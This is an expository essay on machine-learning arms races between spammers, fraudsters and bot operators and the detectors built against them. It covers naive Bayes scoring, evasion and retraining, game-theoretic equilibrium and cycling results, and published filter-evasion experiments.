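# Machine-learning arms races in spam, fraud and bot detection, and what they show about contests between AI attackers and defenders

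## How attackers and defenders use machine learning in the four contests

Spam filters, payment-fraud detectors, ad-fraud detectors and bot detectors are among the oldest large-scale uses of machine learning against opponents who adapt. In each case, an attacker (a spammer, fraudster or bot operator) tries to get something abusive past a detector, a program that scores messages, payments, ad views or accounts for likely abuse. A defender runs the detector and adjusts it when it fails. Defenders have trained detectors on data since the early 1990s. For most of that time, attackers used scripts, rented computers and cheap labour. They gained language models only recently. These are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can write, classify and, as agents, act online. The record of these contests is unusually long, and it bears on what happens once both sides have capable AI, which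 people mostly guess at.

### What the attacker wants and what the defender sees

*Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008) defines spam as unwanted communication that its sender means to deliver to an indiscriminate target in spite of measures to stop it, so the definition already includes an opponent. The sender wants the recipient to receive and act on a payload, which may be an advertisement, a virus or the bait for a fraud. Very few recipients need to act, perhaps one in ten thousand or fewer by Cormack's estimate. The programmer Paul Graham, whose essay *A Plan for Spam* (2002) made statistical filters popular, estimated a lower response rate of at best 15 per million messages, against 3,000 per million for a mailed catalogue. The mail provider sees the words of the message, its headers, the network address of the sending machine and users' complaints. Most of the burden falls on recipients.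 A million people who each spend one second deleting a message lose about 280 hours between them, for which the spammer does not compensate them.

A payment fraudster wants goods or money at someone else's expense. The bank or card issuer sees a transaction record (amount, date, type of merchant, account) and the account's history. *Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) describes some of the patterns that raise suspicion: a sudden change in the rate of spending, a burst of purchases of jewellery or small electrical goods that are easy to resell, or an unusual purchase on a card otherwise used only for petrol. Who bears the loss depends on the country and the kind of payment. For the larger US debit-card issuers covered by the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*, merchants absorbed 49.9% of fraud losses in 2023 and issuers 28.3%, leaving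 more than a fifth to cardholders. For credit transfers in Europe, users bore about 85% of the losses in 2024, according to the European Central Bank (ECB). A bank that runs the detector but does not bear the losses from the fraud it misses has less reason to improve it.

In ad fraud, the attacker is often the publisher of a website or app, or a middleman, who wants payment for views and clicks that no interested person made. The defender may be an advertising platform or a verification company that the advertiser hires. It has to infer whether a person was there from a network address, some details of the browser and device, and the timing of clicks and movements. The advertiser bears the loss, usually without noticing. A recipient can recognise spam and a cardholder can dispute a charge, but there is nobody to report a fake ad view, so the defender has few reliable examples to learn from.

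Bot operators want accounts or access in bulk so they can sell followers, post spam, buy up tickets, try out stolen passwords or copy a site's content. The defender sees sign-up details, network addresses, the pace and pattern of activity, and responses to challenges such as CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Other users, honest buyers and the site itself bear the losses. The defender's motives can be mixed here too, since fake accounts inflate a platform's reported size. Automation alone doesn't prove that a visitor is malicious, because search engines and AI agents running errands for real customers also use programs to visit sites.

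### How a naive Bayes filter scores a message

The naive Bayes spam filter is the simplest example of how all the detectors work. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, built an early one at Stanford and Microsoft Research. The filter starts from messages that people have sorted into spam and good mail. For each word, it counts how many messages of each kind contain it, then uses the counts to calculate how likely the word is to appear in a spam message and how likely it is to appear in a good one.

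Bayes' theorem turns these around, from the probability of the words given spam to the probability of spam given the words. To do so exactly, one would need an estimate for every possible combination of words, which, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, point out, would take impossibly large training sets. The filter therefore assumes that within each class words occur independently of one another. That is the "naive" part, and it is false ("claim" and "prize" keep company), but it lets the program simply multiply the probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. The derivation in the University of Washington's *Notes on Working in Log Space* subtracts the log-probability of good mail from that of spam, whereupon an awkward constant cancels and this remains:

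log [P(spam | message) / P(good | message)] = log [P(spam) / P(good)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | good)]

The left side is the log-odds that the message is spam. The first term on the right reflects how common spam is in general, and each word raises or lowers the total.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training set holds 4,000 spam messages and 6,000 good ones. The starting log-odds are log (4,000/6,000), or −0.41 in natural logarithms. The relevant words have these counts:

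| Word | Spam messages with it | Good messages with it | Ratio of the two rates | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claim | 600 (15%) | 180 (3%) | 5 | +1.61 |
| free | 1,200 (30%) | 300 (5%) | 6 | +1.79 |
| prize | 800 (20%) | 30 (0.5%) | 40 | +3.69 |
| today | 1,000 (25%) | 1,500 (25%) | 1 | 0 |
| meeting | 40 (1%) | 600 (10%) | 0.1 | −2.30 |

The message "Claim free prize today" scores −0.41 + 1.61 + 1.79 + 3.69 + 0 = 6.68, which means odds of about 800 to 1, or a probability of 99.88%. (Some versions also count the absence of words, which the example leaves out.)

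Whether the filter blocks the message depends on the threshold. In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* (2000), Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues gave a rule for setting it. If losing a good message is λ times as bad as letting a spam message through, the filter should block a message only when the odds of spam exceed λ, or equivalently when the probability exceeds λ/(1 + λ). Sahami and colleagues required a probability of 99.9%, so λ was 999 and the log-odds had to exceed 6.91. The prize message gets through at that setting. Graham set his threshold at 90%, or log-odds of 2.20, which is low enough to block it. Later detectors replaced word counts with much richer models, and the other contests use amounts or click timings as inputs, but the detectors still rely on a score and a threshold.

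### Evasion and retraining

Evasion means changing an abusive item so that it passes the detector but still serves the attacker. Suppose the spammer writes "pr1ze" instead of "prize" and adds the word "meeting". A human reader still understands the offer, but "pr1ze" was not in the filter's training data, so the filter ignores it, as filters usually do with unknown words. The score drops to −0.41 + 1.61 + 1.79 − 2.30 = 0.69, or odds of 2 to 1, and the message passes at either threshold.

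Some recipients now press the "spam" button, which gives the defender labelled examples. The defender then retrains the filter on recent mail, including the spam it missed. Suppose "pr1ze" appears in 400 of 4,000 recent spam messages and in none of 6,000 legitimate ones. A count of zero would make the ratio infinite, so the program adds one to each count, a standard correction that Jurafsky and Martin call Laplace smoothing. The misspelling then contributes +6.40, far more than the correct spelling did. With the other counts unchanged, the message scores 7.09 and fails even the strict test.

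Graham had noticed this effect, and it made him optimistic. He reasoned that because disguises make spam easier to detect, spammers would have to write mail indistinguishable from the recipient's ordinary mail, and such bland sales pitches sell very little. The data-mining researcher Tom Fawcett was more pessimistic. In *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2003), he expected spammers to find a way round every new filtering technique in time, since they profit from making spam and legitimate mail look alike. The two views are compatible up to a point, because a filter that spammers eventually evade can still make spamming more expensive.

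The defender deploys a detector, attackers evade it, labels come in, the defender retrains, and the cycle repeats. Much depends on which side gets through it faster. Microsoft trained its first spam filter on the mail of 20 users and left it unchanged for many months; within about a decade it was asking more than 100,000 Hotmail volunteers a day to label a message. Spammers got their own feedback by opening accounts on the same service and sending themselves test messages until one arrived. In payments, the attacker gets feedback faster, because a fraudster learns within seconds whether a purchase went through, while the bank may wait weeks for the cardholder to dispute it.

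Bolton and Hand note that the labels are also unreliable, because undetected fraud enters the training data as legitimate. They add that a detector trained on past cases finds only kinds of fraud that have happened before. They also argue against ever discarding an old detector, because new criminals keep arriving who do not know which tricks have stopped working.

A change in the data does not always mean that attackers or defenders have adapted to each other. In April 2003, advertisements for "Iraq's Most Wanted" playing cards filled mailboxes, but the craze soon faded, and Fawcett observed that few of the words peculiar to it kept much predictive power. Combining one archive of spam with his own legitimate mail, he estimated that spam's weekly share over 2002 ranged from about 67% to 99%. A filter tuned to one week's mix would have been wrong for another even if spammers had not changed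 their tactics.

### Why false positives limit every defender

A defender could stop all abuse by blocking everything, but that would block legitimate items too. A legitimate item that the detector wrongly blocks is called a false positive, and an abusive item that it lets through is a false negative. Lowering the threshold for blocking reduces false negatives but increases false positives. A better detector produces fewer false positives for a given number of false negatives, but the tradeoff remains.

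For example, if 45% of 1,000,000 emails are spam, a filter that catches 99.9% of the spam and misfiles 0.05% of the good mail delivers 450 spam messages and loses 275 good ones. Those filtering rates are close to ones Google has published for Gmail. Sahami and colleagues' threshold implies that losing a good message is 999 times as bad as delivering a spam message (λ = 999). With that weighting, the 275 lost messages account for over 99% of the remaining harm. Halving the spam that gets through would barely change the total, but doubling the false-positive rate to 0.1% would make the filter worse than no filter.

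Androutsopoulos and colleagues ran into this problem in a test. They mixed 481 spam messages with 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and compared the harm from errors with and without a filter. At λ = 999, their plain filter caught 74% of the spam and misfiled only about two good messages, but on their measure it still did more than four times as much harm as having no filter. A version that reduced words to their base forms misfiled no good messages but caught only about 63% of the spam. They concluded that the filter was not safe enough to use where blocked messages are deleted, but would be useful with a safety net, such as returning a blocked message to its sender with a request to resend it to a private address. The spam folder is a similar safety net, but Graham noted that the better the filter is, the less often people check the folder and the more harm each false positive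 does.

Payments pose a different difficulty because fraud is so rare. If 300 of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent, a detector that catches 80% of fraud with a false-positive rate of 0.5% stops 240 frauds and raises about 5,000 false alarms, roughly 21 for every real one. For even half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.024%. Bolton and Hand give a similar example, in which a detector is right about 99% of fraudulent records and 99% of legitimate ones. If one record in a thousand is fraudulent, only about 9 of every 100 alarms are real. Brause, Langsdorf and Hepp, in *Neural Data Mining for Credit Card Fraud Detection*, call any success rate under 99.9% unacceptable. This makes sense because, when one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a system that approves every payment is already 99.9% accurate.

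Each false alarm means a phone call, a declined card at a till or a customer who shops elsewhere. Defenders also use milder responses than blocking, such as a one-time code or a CAPTCHA, but these annoy honest people too. Attackers benefit from this reluctance to block, because a fraudulent payment only has to look no stranger than the unusual things real customers do.

### When each side took up machine learning

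Card issuers were the first of the defenders to use machine learning. FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* dates Falcon, a neural network that scores card payments in real time, to 1992. Soon afterwards Mellon Bank was using a rival system from Nestor. According to American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud*, the bank's investigators were finding four cases of fraud a day, 28 times the previous rate, and the bank expected its losses for 1993 to fall by 40%. These figures come from a satisfied customer soon after it adopted the system, before fraudsters had had much time to respond, so they are weak evidence about how long the gain lasted.

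Machine learning reached spam a few years later. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham traces the idea to two papers at a 1998 conference, one of them by Sahami and colleagues. He thought the other paper's filter was better, but it caught only 92% of spam and marked 1.16% of good mail as spam. He argued that nobody had adopted it because of these error rates. His own 2002 filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and had no false positives, though only on his own mail. Learned detectors for fake ad traffic and fake accounts followed as online advertising and social networks grew.

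Evidence about the attackers is thinner, since they do not publish. The methods visible up to the early 2020s mostly did not involve machine learning: programs that randomised the text of each message, scripts that tried stolen card numbers, networks of infected home computers that specialists rented out (one charged $3 per machine per month), and low-paid workers who solved CAPTCHAs by hand. Image-recognition software that read CAPTCHAs was a partial exception. Attackers had little need for more sophisticated methods while they could keep sending test messages until one got through. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, fluent and varied text in almost any language became very cheap to produce, and later models could also operate a browser. Most of the historical record therefore covers defenders who had machine learning facing attackers who mostly did not.

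### Four possible verdicts, and what to measure

These contests can turn out in four ways. The outcome is stable if a measured result, such as a fraud rate, stays in a narrow band for years while both sides keep changing their tactics. This is a weaker condition than a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could gain by changing its strategy alone. The contest oscillates if a tactic or result repeatedly rises and falls in step with the two sides' moves. Abuse is displaced if it moves from a channel the defender has secured to another channel or to other victims. Finally, the defender may abandon a defence because it no longer stops attackers or because honest users will not put up with it.

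The verdict can differ with what one measures.

| Level | Typical measure | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | Share of spam that uses a given trick | Whether the trick failed or spammers merely found a better one |
| Error rates | False positives and false negatives | Growth in the number of attacks |
| Losses | Money lost; fraud rate | Abuse that nobody reports |
| Spending | Defenders' budgets and attackers' costs | Whether the money achieves anything |

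The fraud rate is fraud losses divided by the value of all payments, often expressed in basis points (hundredths of a percent). If a filter's error rates hold steady for ten years while the volume of spam triples, three times as much spam reaches people, so the result is stable in error rates but worsening in spam delivered. Similarly, a bank's fraud rate may stay flat only because the bank has doubled its security budget. Bolton and Hand write that a company can reduce fraud as far as it likes if it is willing to pay for the effort, but in practice it settles on a commercial compromise. Loss figures therefore reflect how much defenders chose to spend as well as how good their detectors were. Displacement is the easiest of the four to miss, because a bank that counts only card fraud will record a success when fraudsters switch to bank transfers.

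## What game theory predicts: equilibrium or cycles

Game theory is the mathematics of contests in which each side's best move depends on what the other side does. Since 2004, researchers have used it to predict whether a spammer and a filter that keep adapting to each other will settle into stable strategies or keep cycling through earlier ones. Either can happen, depending on how much effort or money it takes to change tactics, how far ahead each side looks and how it learns from its failures.

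### Planning for the disguise

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between a naive Bayes filter and a spammer. Each side has a utility, a number that it tries to make as large as possible:

defender's utility = average over all mail of (value of the filter's decision − cost of measuring the message)

spammer's utility = average over all mail of (value of the filter's decision to the spammer − cost of the disguise)

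In the experiments, the spammer gained 20 for each spam message delivered and nothing for each one blocked. The defender gained 1 for each correct decision, lost 1 for each missed spam message and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for each good message blocked. The defender lost nothing by measuring a message.

The defender moves first and trains an ordinary filter on undisguised mail. The spammer, who knows the filter, then decides how to disguise a message. Each change lowers the message's log-odds score and has a cost, and the spammer wants the set of changes that brings the score down to the threshold at the lowest total cost. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard to solve exactly when there are many words to choose from. Dalvi and colleagues approximated the solution as closely as they liked by rounding the scores and building up the answer word by word. If even the lowest-cost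 disguise costs more than delivery is worth, the spammer sends the message unchanged.

The message "Claim free prize today" scored 6.68 in the earlier example, so its score has to fall by 4.48 to get past Graham's threshold of 2.20. Suppose each added word carries a penalty of 1 for the spammer, and misspelling "prize" carries a penalty of 3 because it puts some readers off. Adding "meeting" lowers the score by 2.30, and we assume "agenda" does the same. Misspelling "prize" and adding one of these words would be enough, with a total penalty of 4. Adding both words is also enough and has a penalty of only 2, so the spammer does that.

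The defender's best reply is to work backwards from each incoming message to the original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into it. The new filter adds up the probabilities of those originals and uses the total as the probability of seeing the message in spam. The figures for good mail stay the same, because ordinary senders don't disguise anything. In the example, the old filter's figures assume that only one prize advertisement in 10,000 contains both "meeting" and "agenda". Once the spammer always adds them, nearly all of them do. Good mail with the same four words still contains the pair one time in 100, so the pair now counts 100 to 1 in favour of spam, and the score rises to about 11.3, which is higher than it was without the disguise. This filter can allow for a disguise before any disguised mail arrives, whereas Graham's could learn one only after seeing it in spam.

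Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on the mail that Androutsopoulos and colleagues had used, a collection called Ling-Spam with 481 spam messages. With the penalty for blocking a good message set at 10, the two filters missed this much spam:

| Spammer's method | Missed by the plain filter | Missed by the adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | – |
| Adding up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
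| Adding up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding twenty well-chosen words got every spam message past the plain filter, but the adversary-aware filter anticipated those words and fully offset the attack. It also blocked no legitimate messages in the two tests with added text, while the plain filter blocked two. If spammers always disguise their mail, a message that looks like undisguised spam is probably legitimate. Replacing words with synonyms was harder to counter, probably because it removes the words that mark a message as spam and adds none that reveal the disguise.

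These figures are a best case for the defender. The adversary-aware filter was given the spammer's penalty for each change and the spammer's rule for choosing changes. The spammer assumed that the filter was still the plain one, but a real spammer would notice that the mail had stopped arriving.

### Why good words lose and regain their value

Dalvi and colleagues therefore ran the game over repeated rounds, using the version in which the spammer adds words. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes copy of the current filter on that filter's decisions, then picked the words that worked best against the copy. The defender responded with a new adversary-aware filter. The two never reached an equilibrium, and the defender's utility alternated between two values.

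The cycle occurs because each new filter is trained on spam written to get past the previous one. At first "meeting" is rare in spam, so it lowers a message's spam score and spammers add it to all their messages. The next filter is trained on spam full of "meeting", so the word no longer helps and spammers drop it. Once the filter is retrained on spam without the word, "meeting" becomes a sign of good mail again and spammers go back to it. While spammers avoid one group of words, they use another.

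Part of this comes from the set-up. Each new copy of the filter learned only from the latest round of mail. Bolton and Hand's advice never to discard an old detector applies here, since a filter trained on several rounds would make an old trick less useful the second time. That probably wouldn't end the cycle, because legitimate mail uses "meeting" too, and the filter can't treat the word as a sign of spam indefinitely. The moves were also all-or-nothing, since the spammer added the best words to every message that needed them and then dropped them all together.

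In every round of the cycle, the adversary-aware filter did much better than a plain filter did on the same mail, so the cycle did not mean that the defender was losing.

### When there is a single equilibrium

Dalvi and colleagues had proved that a Nash equilibrium exists in a simplified game, where each disguise either costs one unit or is impossible. They left the general question open, and noted that computing an equilibrium would usually take far too long. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, found conditions under which there is exactly one. In their game the defender (the "learner") chooses a weight for each feature of a message, and the sender chooses how to alter the messages. Both choose at the same time, and each wants a low cost:

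learner's cost = average of log(1 + e^(−yz)) + ρ₁ × ½ × (length of the weight vector)²

sender's cost = average of log(1 + e^z) + ρ₂ × average of ½ × (distance between altered and original message)²

Here z is the filter's score, which is high for suspected spam, and y is +1 for spam and −1 for good mail. The learner's first term is large when the score puts a message in the wrong class, and the sender's first term is large whenever the score is high. The second terms are regularisers. The learner's regulariser keeps the filter from relying too heavily on a few words. The sender's regulariser represents the expense of altering messages, including sales lost because the advertisement no longer reads well.

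These costs rise smoothly, and each further change costs more than the last. Given that, and limits on how far either side can go, at least one equilibrium exists. If all messages count equally, a sufficient condition for there to be only one is

ρ₁ × ρ₂ ≥ 1.

In words, the cheaper it is for spammers to alter their mail, the more restrained the filter has to be. If ρ₂ is 0.25, then ρ₁ has to be at least 4. The reason is roughly that a filter with very large weights on a few words gives spammers a lot to gain by changing those words, and if changing them is also cheap, a small adjustment by one side provokes a large one by the other. The theorem has a further condition, that the two sides' losses curve in the same way, which Brückner and colleagues call a crucial restriction. (They also retract an earlier theorem by two of them, after the third found a mistake in its proof.)

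A unique equilibrium matters because, if a game has two, the defender can't tell from the game alone which one to prepare for. If the defender prepares for one and the spammer plays the other, both can do arbitrarily badly.

The condition proved stricter than necessary. Brückner and colleagues repeatedly computed the equilibrium from random starting points, using 400 emails each time. Every run ended at the same point when the condition held, and also when the product was only a quarter of the required value. With larger violations, some runs did not converge or moved toward different equilibria.

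They then compared the equilibrium filter with ordinary logistic regression using the F-measure, which combines the share of blocked messages that are spam with the share of spam that is blocked. On mail from an email provider, the ordinary filter scored 0.957 when senders changed nothing and 0.912 when they made their equilibrium changes. The equilibrium filter scored 0.924 and 0.925. It therefore scored 0.033 lower when senders didn't adapt and 0.013 higher when they did, so its expected score is better only if the chance of adaptation is above about 72%. On mailing-list traffic, it scored 0.003 lower without adaptation and 0.018 higher with it, so a chance above about 14% was enough.

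Brückner and colleagues couldn't be sure that real spammers play an equilibrium, so they generated the altered messages themselves. In a more realistic test, they used real mail, training each filter once on old messages and trying it on later ones from four collections, each divided into 20 periods. The equilibrium version of logistic regression did significantly better than the ordinary one in 59 of the 80 periods and significantly worse in 5. The difference was small in a collection that covered only a few months.

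This is good evidence that planning for an opponent makes a filter become outdated more slowly. It is weaker evidence that the real contest has an equilibrium or is near one, because nobody retrained the filters during the test, which a mail provider would do, and the advantage shrank when the filters had more training data. Brückner and colleagues also could not reliably estimate ρ₂, which represents how hard it is for the spammer to adapt, from recent mail, because changing its value barely affected the results they used for tuning. Without a reliable estimate of ρ₂, a defender can't check whether the condition for a unique equilibrium holds.

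### A stable contest can still go badly for the defender

Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, give an example of a contest that reaches equilibrium. Malicious software sends spam from infected computers, and a detector raises an alarm when a computer sends more than a certain number of emails a day. The attacker keeps the number just below the limit, because sending more would trigger the alarm and sending fewer would reduce profits. The defender could lower the limit, but would then flag too many honest users. Neither side gains by changing its strategy, so the infected computers keep sending spam.

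In the formal model, the attacker expects the defender to retrain the detector, and picks the disguise that will be most profitable after the retraining. The resulting error rate can differ greatly from the detector's original one. In one simulation, the detector used a single measurement, which averaged 5 for good items and 1 for bad ones, and it misclassified only 0.22% of items before the attacker did anything. When items were easy to disguise, even the best retrained detector let through a significant share of the bad ones.

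Raising the cost of disguise helped the defender. Once each unit of change cost the attacker a fifth of the full profit, he earned close to nothing, and the error rate at equilibrium began to fall steeply. Raising the cost much further eventually made little difference. Making false positives more expensive for the defender raised both the error rate and the attacker's profit.

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues conclude that a defender should judge a detector by its performance at equilibrium before spending money on it. If that performance isn't good enough, retraining won't help, and the defender has to change the game, for example by measuring something new or by making a false claim harder to keep up. An online lender might demand proof from applicants who say they own a home.

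### Random thresholds

An attacker who knows a fixed limit knows exactly how much he can get away with. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) models a defender who may use any detector, including one chosen at random. The attacker picks an attack with some reward, which he keeps even if he is caught, but he incurs a fixed penalty if the detector catches him. False alarms count against the defender. In most cases this game has no equilibrium in which both sides are predictable. The attacker would move just under a known threshold, and the defender would lower it in response until the false alarms were no longer worth it, then raise it again.

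In equilibrium, the defender chooses the threshold at random, with probabilities that make the attacker indifferent between the attacks he uses. Suppose the penalty for being caught is 100 and the possible attacks are worth 20, 50 and 80. The defender spends 30% of the time flagging attacks worth 50 or more, another 30% flagging only those worth 80, and the remaining 40% flagging nothing. An attack worth 50 then has a 30% chance of detection and nets 20 on average. An attack worth 80 has a 60% chance of detection and also nets 20, the same as the attack worth 20, which is never flagged. The attacker imitates ordinary users, but mostly only their patterns of behaviour that earn him the most. If he used one of these patterns too often, the defender would do better to flag it every time.

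Dritsoula and colleagues say themselves that this doesn't fit spam filtering, because a blocked message earns nothing. It fits a malicious app that makes money before the app store removes it. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, dropped the restriction and again found equilibria only with random choices on both sides. They illustrated the result with 284,807 real card transactions and an imaginary thief who gains the amount of the payment if it goes through and nothing otherwise. For payments above some amount G, the defender's rule is

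chance of blocking a payment of amount A = 1 − G/A.

At the lowest false-alarm cost tested, the bank blocked a €700 payment about 90% of the time, which puts G near €70. It would then block a €140 payment half the time, so the thief could expect about €70 from either payment. When false alarms cost about twelve times as much, the bank blocked the €700 payment only about 10% of the time.

Randomising doesn't always help the defender. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) studied a defender who has two detectors and an attacker who tries to reconstruct them from their decisions. Against targeted attacks, the defender did best by choosing between the two with equal probability, even if one was more accurate. Against indiscriminate attacks, the defender usually did best by always using the more accurate detector. Bulk spam is closer to an indiscriminate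 attack, so random thresholds look more promising for fraud than for ordinary spam.

An equilibrium in which both sides randomize would be easy to mistake for a cycle, because tactics and thresholds would change constantly even though the probabilities behind them stayed fixed. The difference is that in a cycle, today's tactics help to predict tomorrow's.

### Learning rules that circle the equilibrium

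Even if an equilibrium exists, two sides that learn from experience may not find it. In *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied a large family of learning rules in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Each side keeps a running total of what every option would have earned so far and shifts towards the options with the highest totals, without switching to them entirely. The family includes multiplicative weights, a standard rule in which an option's weight grows exponentially with its total.

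They proved that if the game has an equilibrium in which both sides use all of their options, these rules don't converge to it. From almost any starting point, the two sides circle the equilibrium and repeatedly return arbitrarily close to where they began. Their choices, averaged over time, do converge to the equilibrium.

Here is a small example with invented numbers. Spammers have two tactics, A and B, and the defender can tune the filter to one of them at a time. The filter catches 90% of spam when it is tuned to the tactic in use and 40% otherwise. At equilibrium each side splits its effort evenly and the filter catches 65%. Let x be the share of spam that uses A, and y the share of the time that the filter is tuned to A. If both sides learn by multiplicative weights at the same speed, then the quantity

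x(1 − x) × y(1 − y)

never changes. At equilibrium it equals 0.0625. If spammers start with 90% of their mail on A while the defender splits evenly, it is 0.0225 and remains so, which means that the two sides can never arrive at the equilibrium. The defender tunes the filter to A, spammers move to B, the defender follows, and spammers return to A. The share of spam using A swings between 90% and 10%, and the catch rate between 55% and 75%. Over each full cycle the catch rate averages exactly 65%.

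The tactics oscillate widely and the weekly catch rate moves noticeably, but an annual average covering many cycles would be almost flat.

The theorem allows the two sides to use different rules from the family, and it still holds after certain rescalings of the payoffs. But it assumes that both sides adjust continuously and have directly opposed interests, and a spammer's profit isn't exactly the defender's loss. Mertikopoulos and colleagues found that in zero-sum games generally, these rules can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium in which each side sticks to one option. The random equilibria above don't meet that condition. Dritsoula and colleagues showed that their game has the same best replies as a zero-sum one, so attackers and defenders who learned this way would probably circle its equilibrium too.

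Brückner and colleagues found their equilibrium using two other rules, which do converge. In the first, each side works out its best reply but moves only part of the way towards it. The step is small enough to reduce what the two sides could still gain by changing. In the second, the extragradient method, both sides take a trial step, work out what they would do from there, and use that to make the real move from where they started.

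In the simplest zero-sum game, each side's incentive to move is proportional to the other side's distance from equilibrium. If both sides react only to the current position, with a step size of one half, they move about 12% further from equilibrium at each step. With the same step size, the extragradient method, which looks ahead, brings them about 10% closer at each step.

Brückner and colleagues guarantee that both rules converge only under their conditions for a unique equilibrium, and they ran the rules on a computer that had both sides' objective functions. Real opponents don't share this information or agree on step sizes. A defender can simulate the spammer's next move, but the adversary-aware filter did this and still ended up in a cycle. Cycling isn't inevitable, since convergent rules exist, but there is little reason to expect spammers and mail providers to use them.

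### Who switches faster

So far the models have left out how long it takes to change tactics. Suppose again that a filter catches 90% of spam when tuned to the current tactic and 40% otherwise, but that spammers can now always invent a new tactic. Once the filter has caught up with them, they need *a* days to switch, and during that time it catches 90%. After they switch, the defender needs *d* days to retune, and meanwhile the filter catches 40%. Then the cycle begins again, so

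average catch rate = (90a + 40d) / (a + d).

If both sides adapt equally fast, the filter catches 65% of spam on average. If spammers need 9 days to adapt and the defender needs 1, the average is 85%, and if those times are reversed, it is 45%. The average depends only on the ratio of the two times. If AI made both sides ten times as fast, there would be ten times as many cycles in a year, but the same amount of spam would get through. If both sides start at 10 days and only the defender speeds up to 5, the average rises to about 73%, but it falls back to 65% when spammers also reach 5.

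Speed is mainly an advantage against opponents who do one thing at a time. If a slower attacker splits his mail evenly between two tactics and the defender can tune the filter to only one at a time, the filter catches 65% of the mail however quickly the defender retunes it. A slow defender can get the same protection by tuning the filter to each of two known tactics half the time, in an order the attacker can't predict.

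The result that equal acceleration changes nothing depends on several assumptions. The first is that spam volume is constant. If spammers send three times as much while the filter is out of date, the average catch rate with equal speeds falls from 65% to 52.5%. The result also assumes that every new tactic works as well as the last and that retuning always restores the full 90%. Faster cycles could use up the good tactics sooner, which would favour the defender, or AI could make it easier to find better ones. Finally, the formula ignores the cost of each switch, and ten times as many switches might be too expensive for one side.

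The assumption most likely to fail is that both sides can speed up by the same factor. Suppose each side needs 10 days, but 5 of the defender's are spent waiting for customers to report fraud. AI can't shorten that wait. If it makes everything else ten times as fast, the attacker needs 1 day and the defender 5.5, and the average catch rate drops from 65% to about 48%. If the attacker instead had the unavoidable 5-day wait, perhaps for new accounts to become usable, the same speedup would raise the catch rate to about 82%.

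## Laboratory and field experiments on filters, fraud detectors and phishing

Game theory doesn't establish how much money or effort each move takes, or how much it gains against a real detector. Experiments can measure both, usually by keeping one side fixed while the other adapts. Researchers have run such experiments on spam filters since the mid-2000s, less often on card-fraud detectors, and recently on phishing, in which an attacker poses as someone the recipient trusts to get a click, a password or a payment.

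### What a spammer learns by testing a filter

In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how much a spammer can learn about a filter by sending test messages to his own account. They used 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail volunteers to train a naive Bayes filter, which works out each word's weight separately, and a maximum-entropy filter, which is logistic regression on words and sets all the weights together. Both ran at a false-positive rate of 10%, which is too high for any mail provider to accept, although some of the apparent errors were the volunteers' labelling mistakes. The filters were easier to fool when the rate was set at 5%.

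The attack was to add words typical of legitimate mail, like "meeting" in the earlier example, to spam. Lowd and Meek estimated how many such words would get half of the blocked spam through. Random dictionary words backfired, because spammers had used them as padding so often that the words had become a sign of spam. Words that were common in news articles or newsgroup posts but rare in spam worked, and a spammer could choose them without sending any test messages. With tests, he could find a message that the filter only just blocked, then add words one at a time to see which got it through.

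| Spammer's method | Words needed against naive Bayes (tests sent) | Words needed against maximum entropy (tests sent) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from public text | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Using the first good words that tests reveal | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Searching for the best words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Before any attack, the maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter. Once spammers could send test messages, the maximum-entropy filter was much easier to beat because it put large weights on some words. Brückner and colleagues' condition for a unique equilibrium also penalises large weights. Whether the tests are worth sending depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 tests reasonable for a spammer who wants to get 10 million messages past a filter, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

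In a companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied how close a spammer can get to the smallest change that disguises his message from a filter. Reconstructing the whole filter is hard. They proved that even determining whether a given word can ever change the filter's decision is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But a spammer doesn't need the whole filter. He can start from a message that passes and gradually make it more like his advertisement, keeping only the changes that still get through. If every word change counts equally, this procedure always finds a disguise that requires at most twice the minimum number of changes, and the number of tests stays manageable as the vocabulary grows.

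In practice it did better than that. Over half the time, the disguise changed at most 17% more words than the minimum, and in the worst case 50% more. The median number of tests ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words. These figures exclude the runs (16% for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy) that failed at the start because swapping words in the body of the message revealed no useful words. A real spammer could try again with a different message.

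### Retraining as a remedy and as a weakness

Lowd and Meek also let the defender respond. They disguised the spam in half of their test mail, retrained the filters on it, and tested the old and retrained filters on the other half. The table shows the change in spam blocked, compared with the old filter before any attack.

| Filter and attack | Old filter | Retrained filter |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, first good words | −62.5% | +0.02% |
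| Naive Bayes, best words | −87.2% | +1.4% |
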